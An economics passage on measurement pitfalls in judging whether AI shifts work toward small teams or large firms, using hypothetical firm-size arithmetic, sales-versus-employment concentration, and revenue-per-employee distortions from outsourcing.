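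Average firm size can rise whether mid-sized firms' share of employment grows or shrinks. In a hypothetical economy with 90 firms of four people, nine mid-sized firms of 100 and one firm of 1,000, the average firm has about 23 employees, and the mid-sized firms employ 40% of all workers. If each mid-sized firm grows to 150 people, the average rises to 27 and their share of employment rises to 50%. If each instead shrinks to 50 while the largest firm doubles in size, the average rises to 28 and their share falls to 16%.

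Figures for the largest firms similarly don't show the size of the remaining firms. If the top four retailers in an industry have just over 40% of sales, the firms with the other almost 60% could be mid-sized chains or single shops. Sales figures can also exaggerate how much work has moved to large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that concentration had risen more by sales than by employment, which is what "scale without mass" would produce.

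Growth in the number of businesses without employees would fit the prediction about small teams, but that number includes delivery drivers and people with a weekend sideline. A more informative measure would be the number of businesses with few or no employees that earn as much as firms in the same industry used to earn with twenty employees.

Revenue per employee can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A company with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue brings in $200,000 per employee. If it moves 40 of those jobs to a supplier and keeps the same revenue, the figure rises to $333,000, even if everyone does the same work as before. In Coase's terms, the company has moved its boundary. Subtracting payments to suppliers from revenue would remove most of this effect.

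Researchers could compare mid-sized firms' share of employment and output in industries that use AI heavily and in those that hardly use it, starting before 2022. They would also need to follow individual firms. Otherwise, a company that used AI to grow from 300 employees to 3,000 would leave the mid-sized group and look like evidence that mid-sized firms were declining.
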